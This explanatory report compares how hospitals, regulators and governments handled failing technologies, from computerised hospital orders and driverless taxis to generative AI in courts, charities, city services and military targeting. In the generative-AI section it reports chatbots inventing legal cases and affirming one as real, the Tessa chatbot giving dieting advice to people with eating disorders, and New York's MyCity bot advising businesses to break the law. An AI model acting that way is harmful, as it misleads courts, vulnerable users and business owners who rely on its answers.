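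Stanford's children's hospital, Lucile Packard, switched to computerised orders in November 2007, also with Cerner software and also all at once. Deaths across the hospital then fell by 20% over 18 months, after adjustment. Christopher Longhurst, who led the study that found this and was in charge of the hospital's medical computing, told *Today's Hospitalist* (*Finally, some good news about CPOE*, 2010) that staff had planned for 18 months and run the system alongside paper before the launch. For six months afterwards, staff kept using paper orders for critically ill premature babies because they could not register the babies in the computer fast enough, an exception Pittsburgh had not made.

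Longhurst concluded that how a hospital introduces the software matters more than which software it buys. The contrast between Pittsburgh and Seattle supports him, since both used the same product. The 20% fall at Stanford is weaker evidence. Like the Pittsburgh result, it comes from comparing one hospital before and after a launch, so it calls for at least as much caution, and its confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 40%. Medication harm did not fall significantly, so Longhurst suggested faster delivery of urgent drugs and tests as the explanation instead.

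The evidence on drug errors is better. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, which pooled studies of hospital care, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computerised orders as with paper ones. It excluded studies of children, and most of the studies compared the same hospital before and after the switch. Pittsburgh's figures had also improved on this measure, and Upperman, Staley and Friend (2005), in *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management*, reported a successful launch there one month before Han and colleagues reported the deaths. Both reports can be true, because a hospital that counted only drug errors would have missed deaths caused by giving the right drugs late.

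### Did organised doctors make the difference?

It is fairly clear that organised users stopped the system in Los Angeles, but less clear that measured harm failed to stop the one in Pittsburgh. Cedars-Sinai's officials did not believe that patients were in danger, so they acted because the doctors revolted. The hospital also couldn't easily overrule these doctors. Many of the 2,000 doctors entitled to treat patients there had private practices, so they lost income with every extra hour at the computer and could presumably have taken their patients elsewhere. Full-time staff doctors objected less.

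However, protest by users isn't enough by itself. The University of Virginia's medical centre required its doctors to order by computer from 1988, and its residents (doctors in training) confronted the management over it. The centre briefly switched the system off, then made changes and kept it. According to Massaro's 1993 account, as summarised in the blog post *UPMC as ground for IT tests on children* (2009), the residents eventually adjusted, though a few on busy wards still spent more than four hours a day at the computer. Residents depend on the hospital for their training, so they had much less power than the private doctors of Los Angeles.

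The second half of the comparison is less certain, because the measurement came too late to test it. Han and colleagues published in December 2005, three years after the launch, when the hospital had apparently already solved the problem. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that the whole rise had occurred in the first three months. The magazine reported that James Levin and his colleagues in Pittsburgh had looked for the causes and reversed the rise. Neither Longhurst nor the magazine gave monthly figures. If both accounts are right, the study was no reason to switch the system off in 2005, and nobody knows what managers would have done with the same numbers in January 2003.

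The hospital's account is a little hard to follow. In 2009 Daniel Martich, chief medical information officer of the group that owns the hospital, told BusinessWeek that the study was flawed, and also that the hospital had since resolved all the problems the study identified. He said technology had helped to reduce deaths there over the long run.

Carcillo thought hospitals kept such systems because of money, and doubted that administrators would give up one they had paid a lot for unless an agency forced them to. Cedars-Sinai doesn't fit this explanation well. Its doctors had heard that the hospital had spent $34 million, a figure officials called too high, yet it stopped using its system after three months. Spending may have mattered more in Pittsburgh, where the hospital's parent group had business ties with the supplier, Cerner. In May 2006, five months after the study appeared, the group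 and Cerner announced a three-year joint venture to develop and sell medical software, to which each would contribute $10 million in cash, services and intellectual property. The venture came too late to explain why the hospital kept the system in 2003, but it would have made a later withdrawal embarrassing.

Buying the software also gave Pittsburgh help that Cedars-Sinai lacked. Several other children's hospitals used Cerner's system, and by 2010 a group of them met every six months to share order sets and lessons. No other hospital had Cedars-Sinai's program. Allegheny County could repair its risk score more easily because it owned it, but a hospital that owns its software must do all the repairs itself.

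Neither hospital's failure led others to give up on electronic ordering. Stanford began its project a month after the Pittsburgh study appeared, and responded by adding deaths to the figures its board reviewed. Adoption was still slow, with about 6% of American hospitals having electronic ordering for doctors in 2005, and Longhurst still putting the figure at roughly 10% in 2010. The bad publicity may have slowed adoption, but the systems were also expensive and had a long-standing reputation for being hard to introduce.

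### Federal money

In 2009 Congress included money for electronic health records in its economic stimulus. *The Dubious Promise of Digital Medicine* (Terhune, Epstein and Arnst, 2009) puts the programme at $19.6 billion and quotes the head of Cerner calling it "a beautiful opportunity for us". The programme paid bonuses to those who adopted certified records and penalised those who did not (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009). Electronic ordering is now nearly universal in American hospitals.

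The payments also made it more expensive to abandon computerised orders. Cedars-Sinai could return to paper in 2003 and lose only what it had already spent, but a hospital that did the same after 2009 would have given up federal money as well. Longhurst worried that the deadlines rewarded hospitals for launching quickly instead of properly, and most critics had blamed a hurried launch for the deaths in Pittsburgh.

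### The Veterans Affairs pause

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest public hospital system, had its own electronic records long before most hospitals. In 2017 it began replacing them with a system from Cerner, which Oracle now owns. The first site went live in October 2020 and four more followed in 2022. Inspectors counted 360 major incidents, including outages and slowdowns, between the first launch and the end of August 2022. MDedge's *VA restarts EHR rollout after addressing issues* also cites an investigation by The Spokesman-Review and The Washington Post, which found that the system played a role in more than 4,400 cases of patient harm and six deaths.

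In April 2023 the VA stopped installing the system at new sites, except at a centre in North Chicago, which went live in March 2024. The five sites already using it did not go back to the old records, so the pause protected patients at hospitals that had not yet switched, while patients at the hospitals with the problems had to wait for repairs. The opposite happened in Switzerland after Basel's lost votes, when Basel stopped and the other cantons carried on.

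The VA announced in December 2024 that it would prepare to resume the rollout of its electronic health record. Denis McDonough, then secretary, said interruptions for clinicians had been falling since January, according to Federal News Network's *VA EHR to resume rollout in mid-2026, after clinicians see fewer crashes* (2024). Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported in January 2026 that 32 of the inspector general's recommendations were still not fully in place. MeriTalk reported that Congress held back 30% of the programme's $3.4 billion until July 2026 and required, among other things, four launches in a row without incident.

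The restart began in April 2026 with four medical centres in Michigan, and 13 sites were live within six months. In November, GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026) reported that VA officials said the Michigan centres were generally meeting their targets, but that the VA had not finished surveying users. The VA had also not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations and still lacked a complete schedule for the whole programme.

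The VA plans 26 more sites in 2027 and about 170 in all by 2031, so 19 sites are roughly a ninth of the total. The department has raised the limit on Oracle's contract to $27 billion. Oliverio (2026), in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*, reports that auditors are still waiting for the records behind its estimate of $56.5 billion for the programme.

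## Driverless taxis after the Uber and Cruise crashes

When a self-driving car hits someone, there is usually video within hours, and one company is responsible for the car. By contrast, the deaths at Pittsburgh's children's hospital became public three years after the software launch, and experts still disagreed about the cause. Two American companies left the self-driving business after crashes. Uber's test car killed a woman in 2018, and Cruise's driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street in 2023. Their rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown from two cities to 15 since spring 2023.

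### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. That was probably enough time to brake, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. But the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its prediction of her path kept changing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before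 the impact.

To avoid needless hard stops, Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the software was driving and relied on the operator instead. But the system was "not designed to alert the operator", according to the investigators' first report, quoted by Connecticut Public (2018). The operator looked away from the road for several seconds, until just before the impact. She said she had been checking the system's display, but police concluded that she had been watching a television show.

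The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona for not overseeing the tests properly.

Uber immediately stopped all its road tests and soon closed its Arizona programme. It restarted nine months later in Pittsburgh, with a few cars on a short route, in daylight, at low speed and with two employees in each car. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit, which was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, to the start-up Aurora. Since Uber kept the unit for more than two years after the crash, cost was probably the main reason for the sale, though the nine-month halt must have set the programme back.

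No company was selling driverless rides at the time of the Uber crash in March 2018, so the crash could not have slowed the growth of that business. Waymo launched its first paid service that December in the suburbs of Phoenix, including Tempe, at first with a person at the wheel.

### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, InsideEVs reported.

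At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk near Market Street against a red signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane, and drove off. The taxi braked hard but ran over her. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, it then stopped for less than a tenth of a second. The sensors had not detected that she was underneath, so the taxi began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

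Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees had information about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it at the meeting. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise's employees say they played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. Senior managers had spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed the taxi for the whole collision and left out the Nissan.

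Cruise also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It gave a paralegal main responsibility for the reports, and the first two left out the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing.

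Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. It called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead officials. In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The settlement undermines the firm's finding, at least for the written report to NHTSA, though the firm could still be right about the meeting with the DMV.

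### Crash, concealment and cost

The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise taxi had run over a woman, but it left the company's permits in place for three weeks, so the collision alone probably would not have led to a suspension. The DMV suspended the permits after learning that the taxi had also dragged the woman and that Cruise had not disclosed this. Its order gave a separate ground for each, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

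If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV could still have suspended the permits because the cars were unsafe. But the DMV had earlier asked Cruise to halve its fleet, which suggests it might have chosen a milder response. Engineers can correct a dangerous manoeuvre with new software, and officials can test the result. It is harder for a company to show that its reports are now honest, which may be why the concealment did more lasting damage than the software fault.

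The DMV's order was a pause by this report's definitions, because Cruise could apply to have its permits back once it corrected the faults. The department set no end date and let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise also stopped its driverless service in other states. It had planned to launch in more than a dozen cities in 2024, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Instead it lost most of its senior managers and about a quarter of its staff.

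GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, but did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. According to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024), more than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016.

Cost was a real reason for closing Cruise, as Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable crash. But the Cruise crash made the cost harder to justify. GM cut its spending on Cruise afterwards, according to the Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024), and Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides while Waymo expanded. Cruise might eventually have closed anyway, but without the suspension it would have entered 2024 with paying passengers.

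### Waymo's growth

No public series covers Waymo's rides month by month from 2023. The figures below up to April 2025 come from Waymo's announcements. Later figures come from CBS News, for 2025, and from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which uses data that California requires Waymo to report. The city counts come from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

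| Date | Cities | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2 | More than 10,000 a week, not all paid |
| August 2024 | 3 | More than 100,000 a week |
| April 2025 | 4 | More than 250,000 a week |
| Late 2025 | 5 | More than 1 million a month in California alone |
| September 2026 | 14 | 1.53 million that month in California |
| November 2026 | 15 | – |

The total number of monthly trips across all cities in late 2026 is uncertain. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), a blog post based on Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, gives that figure only as a question. Waymo's cars had driven about 7 million miles without a human driver by October 2023 and 127 million by September 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, they drove 33.3 million miles in California alone.

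Waymo's rides grew tenfold between May 2023 and August 2024, and the Cruise crash happened during that period. Any effect the crash had on Waymo's rides must have been too small or too short to show in such sparse figures. Driverless rides across the sector almost certainly fell in late 2023, because Cruise's dropped to zero, but Waymo soon made up the loss.

Growth slowed in 2026. In California it was already weakening in the first quarter, and weekly rides then fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to about 288,000 in July and August. Hubbard points out that the fall coincided with a suspension of freeway rides from May to the end of July. Weekly rides recovered to about 357,000 in September, only 8% above the April peak, though monthly rides were up 50% on a year earlier.

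### Injury rates and the freeway ban

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's published studies compare its cars' crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers, most of whom work for Waymo, raise that estimate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA are public, so outsiders can check its crash count more easily than the estimate for human drivers.

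Waymo's collision record also improved in the regulator's data, which include no comparison with human drivers. The company reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however slight.

An average can hide a recurring fault, and Waymo has had several. In late 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such a recall is usually a software update, and the cars stay in service. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 that left a student with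 minor injuries.

In May 2026, Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas after some of its cars drove into flooded areas. A day later, it took its cars off freeways because of how they handled construction zones (SFist, 2026). In June, it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles over the construction zone problem (Dent, 2026). It began returning to freeways at the end of July.

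The repair failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other state. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

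The fleet grew by almost a fifth between the two freeway recalls, so operations narrowed in one respect while expanding in others.

### Permits for one company at a time

California grants driverless permits to individual companies, and the DMV can suspend one immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. In October 2023 it could therefore suspend Cruise's permits without deciding anything about Waymo. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu repeated the city's call for the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless taxis with the DMV, to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. The commission left Waymo's permission in place.

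Passengers could still call a taxi with a human driver, so closing the whole driverless market would have inconvenienced them little. Suspending Cruise alone was less disruptive still. Waymo used different software, so a flaw in Cruise's cars was not evidence of the same flaw in Waymo's. Swiss cantons could not suspend one online voting supplier and keep another in 2019, because they all depended on the same one.

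Removing an operator this way works best when it has a rival. Cruise had one, but Waymo has hardly any in California, where only one or two companies hold a driverless deployment permit, according to a State Assembly paper. Suspending Waymo's permit would now end most of the state's driverless rides, which may be partly why the DMV barred it only from freeways. The DMV may also have judged that the fault affected only freeways, or given Waymo credit for being more open than Cruise. We can't tell from the restriction alone which of these reasons mattered.

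### Growth that ride counts miss

There are signs that Waymo would have grown faster under looser rules or with a more trusting public, though ride counts can't measure this. The DMV approved a larger service area in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, but the company also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which came on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo had planned to be in more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, but by mid-November it was in 15. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because the legislature didn't support it. Four of Waymo's cities are in Texas, where state law stops cities from regulating self-driving cars.

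The number of companies with a permit to test in California with a safety driver has also fallen, from a peak of 58 to 36, according to the Assembly paper. Some companies probably left because of cost, as Ford and Volkswagen did. There are no statistics on the passengers Cruise would have carried in the dozen cities it planned to serve.

The objection is convincing about the level of growth but less so about its cause. California's two-permit system existed before Cruise's crash. Of all these delays, the freeway suspensions are the most clearly linked to visible failures, and those failures were Waymo's own.

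The effects of public distrust are harder to trace. Soon after the Tempe crash, the motoring association AAA found that 73% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. While driverless taxis are scarce, a company can fill them with people who aren't afraid, so distrust has little effect on ride counts. That scarcity may be easing in California, where 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in the third quarter of 2026 were without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, but also that cars may have been driving empty to prepare new areas, or may have been badly spread out because of the freeway suspension.

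## Generative AI in courts, hospitals, schools and government

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because Waymo needs a state permit. Generative AI, software that writes text or produces images on request, mostly reached institutions without anyone's permission. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, pupils, lawyers and doctors began using it on their own phones and computers, often before their schools or employers had a policy. Several of the cases below don't count as rollbacks under this report's definitions because the institution tried to stop a technology it had never adopted.

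| System | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in New York City schools | Nothing specific; officials cited safety and accuracy | Narrowing, lifted after about four months |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A leak of users' data | Pause of about four weeks |
| Chatbots used for legal research | Invented cases in filings and in judges' rulings | Repair |
| Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot | Dieting advice to people with eating disorders | Rollback |
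| Software that writes doctors' notes | Invented text | Entrenchment |
| MyCity, New York City's chatbot for businesses | Advice to break the law | Entrenchment, then a decision to close it |
| GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot | Wrong answers in a pilot | Repair |
| Maven, a US military targeting system | A strike on a school, with AI's part disputed | Entrenchment |

### Two short bans

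New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the ban on 18 May (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban*, 2023). Other districts had copied the ban (Klein, *180 Degree Turn*, 2023). By October the city was setting up a policy laboratory to guide its use of AI.

The ban was milder than the headlines suggested. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the schools chancellor, Banks (2023), explained that the city had put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school could ask for access. He still thought the restriction had signalled fear. When officials consulted teachers, they found that some were already using ChatGPT to plan lessons and that one middle school had pupils check its answers for accuracy.

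Italy's ban on ChatGPT followed an actual failure, a fault in March 2023 that exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. At the end of that month the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The authority then set conditions for lifting the order, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

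A school can block a website on its own network, but pupils can open the same site on a phone or at home, where most homework gets done. The ban therefore mostly affected teachers who wanted to use ChatGPT openly in class and pupils who had no other device. People also evaded Italy's nationwide order. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries around the date of the ban. Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. If most determined users return within days, an institution that keeps its ban must continue the inconvenient work of enforcing it for little protection.

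The Basel government could end online voting because it ran the only official voting system. Schools and regulators had no comparable control over generative AI. The Italian order may still have been worth issuing, since OpenAI made changes after the block that it had not made before.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have had more visible failures with generative AI than any other institution, largely because the failures are easy to prove. Opposing lawyers can look up whether a cited case exists, and they have every reason to.

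The first case to attract wide attention came in New York in 2023. A lawyer representing a client in a suit against the airline Avianca relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered yes. In June the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. The list passed 500 entries in November 2025 and 1,000 the following spring. Many of the entries concern people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the error rate can't be calculated from the list. Even if that rate stayed constant, the list would grow if more people used chatbots or more judges checked.

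Courts have imposed harsher penalties as more lawyers have filed documents containing AI fabrications. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines weren't stopping the practice. In September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were false.

Some judges also demanded disclosure. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule, then abandoned it in June 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for every citation. Their objection has some merit, since a certificate may do little to make careless lawyers check their citations.

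In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as false quotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against his rules, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the search chatbot Perplexity. Both judges tightened their checks. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites.

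None of these courts tried to ban the software outright. Judges can punish lawyers, but they learn that a lawyer used a chatbot only when something goes wrong, so the rules target unchecked citations rather than the tool. Users also have to correct the errors, because the company whose software invented the cases isn't before the court.

### A charity's chatbot and doctors' notes

The US National Eating Disorders Association gave up its chatbot much faster. In spring 2023 the charity was closing its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Johnson and colleagues, who studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, describe how activists then posted on social media that Tessa gave harmful advice. One of them, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had encouraged her to lose weight by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous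 for many people with an eating disorder. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to a program originally limited to prewritten answers. A manager at the charity first denied Maxwell's account, but the charity took Tessa down on 30 May, within about a day of her post.

The charity had hardly any fallback because its helpline was about to close. It could do without one because, unlike a hospital with a sepsis alarm, it had no duty to provide the service. An institution that is free to stop offering a service can therefore roll back a technology without replacing it, but the people who used the service lose it.

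Public awareness of an algorithm, and access to it, also affect whether an organisation abandons it, according to Johnson and colleagues. Anyone could question Tessa and post a screenshot of the answer, while a family in Allegheny County can't see its own risk score. But the researchers relied on public documents and suspect that organisations had motives they didn't publish. The charity behind Tessa was already under attack for dismissing its helpline staff, which made their replacement harder to defend.

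Software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes has fared much better. In October 2024 Associated Press reporters found that Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text, sometimes invents whole sentences, but no wave of withdrawals followed. One note-writing product built on Whisper, from the company Nabla, had about 30,000 users in some 40 health systems. Nabla deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who doubted a sentence couldn't go back and listen.

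In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that had adopted a similar product from the company Abridge that spring. He alleged that Sharp had recorded his appointment without asking and that the notes falsely recorded his consent. Even if the allegations are true, Sharp could address the complaint by asking patients first and correcting the notes, without giving up the software.

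Doctors have a strong reason to keep note-writing software, because writing notes takes hours of their day. In 2002, doctors at Cedars-Sinai revolted against software that added hours to their work, and the hospital stopped using it. Note-writing software makes errors, but these mostly affect patients, who rarely read their notes closely enough to find them. Because the doctor signs the note and remains responsible for it, the hospital can treat a sentence the software invented as the doctor's failure to proofread.

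### Two government chatbots

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot, arguing that the city had to try such technology in real use to fix it. The city strengthened the warnings on the page.

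The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who had just succeeded Adams, called it unusable and announced that he would end it to save money. Journalists had shown in 2024 that the chatbot was unreliable, so its quality alone doesn't explain the timing. Mamdani faced a large budget gap and, like the newcomers in Kuipers and colleagues' review, had no stake in what the previous administration had set up. Business owners can still find the rules on the city's website or by phone, so the public lost little from the closure.

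The British government kept its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which uses the government's own web pages to answer questions. It tested the system with about 1,000 people and published the results in January 2024. Most users found the answers useful, but some answers were wrong, and the team concluded that the chatbot was not yet accurate enough for an official site. It improved the system and tested it again that November with up to 15,000 business users.

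The two governments differed mainly in when they tested their chatbots. British officials found the errors themselves in a limited trial, when they could treat faults as a reason for more work. New York had already opened its chatbot to every business in the city, so reporters ran the first published test and officials had to defend a live service. GOV.UK Chat also had a much smaller audience when it failed, so its survival is weak evidence of how the British government would react to a public scandal.

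### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

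The US military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven brings satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into one program, suggests and ranks targets, and helps match them with weapons. At the time it also ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents, while The Next Web reports that Maven used Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

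Journalists have since reported several causes:

- The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list people had built up over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers without older pictures to compare had little reason to notice, Albergotti's sources said.
- An analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder.
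- Commanders bypassed repeated warnings to check old target data again, three sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
- Shrivastav, in *Minab School Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that blamed outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, rushed targeting and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

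Only the last of these gives AI a direct role. Albergotti's sources thought an AI system probably would not have made the mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes that killed civilians, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

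These accounts can be reconciled. People may have put the compound on the list and failed to update it, while Maven let commanders work through the list faster than anyone could recheck it. In that case, the software did not choose the school but made it less likely that someone would catch the error. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon's investigation had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't check how much weight the investigators gave to each factor.

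Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians and connects it with its prospects in a divided Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the strike broke none of Anthropic's rules because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that he couldn't know whether people had followed that principle without knowing how they had used the model. Amodei might answer that the rule concerns who approves a strike, which he could know from how Maven works, but a person who approves a target every few minutes can satisfy that rule without examining any of the targets.

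The public doesn't know whether Maven suggested the compound or only processed it, whether Claude summarised anything about it, or whether anyone asked for the automatic image comparison that could have shown the new walls. Publishing the Pentagon's findings might not settle these questions. When Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, asked about an American strike in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that the military couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without such records, an institution can't measure the harm its software does or rule the software out as a cause.

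Congress has tried to force disclosure. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a further demand in July. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the findings. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. Four months later, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

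### Maven after Minab

The military has used Maven more since the strike. About 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, while the deaths in Minab were in the news, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

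Albergotti had expected a different reaction. He pointed out in March that single crashes had ended the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise, and thought the public would judge deaths caused by automation more harshly than others. He may be right about the public. But Cruise needed a permit from a separate regulator, whereas the Pentagon decides for itself whether to keep Maven. Hegseth had also promised an "AI-first" strategy the month before the war. The bereaved families live in a country at war with the United States and cannot vote in US elections.

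Leaving Maven is also getting harder. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which leaves fewer fallbacks. The failure has even become an argument for more AI, which The Decoder notes is supposed to close the gaps that the investigators found. That could be a sensible fix if the new tools flag outdated entries, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

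The Pentagon did remove one component, Claude, from Maven months before September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The removal followed a dispute that was public before the Minab strike and had nothing to do with it. Anthropic had refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two are still in court.

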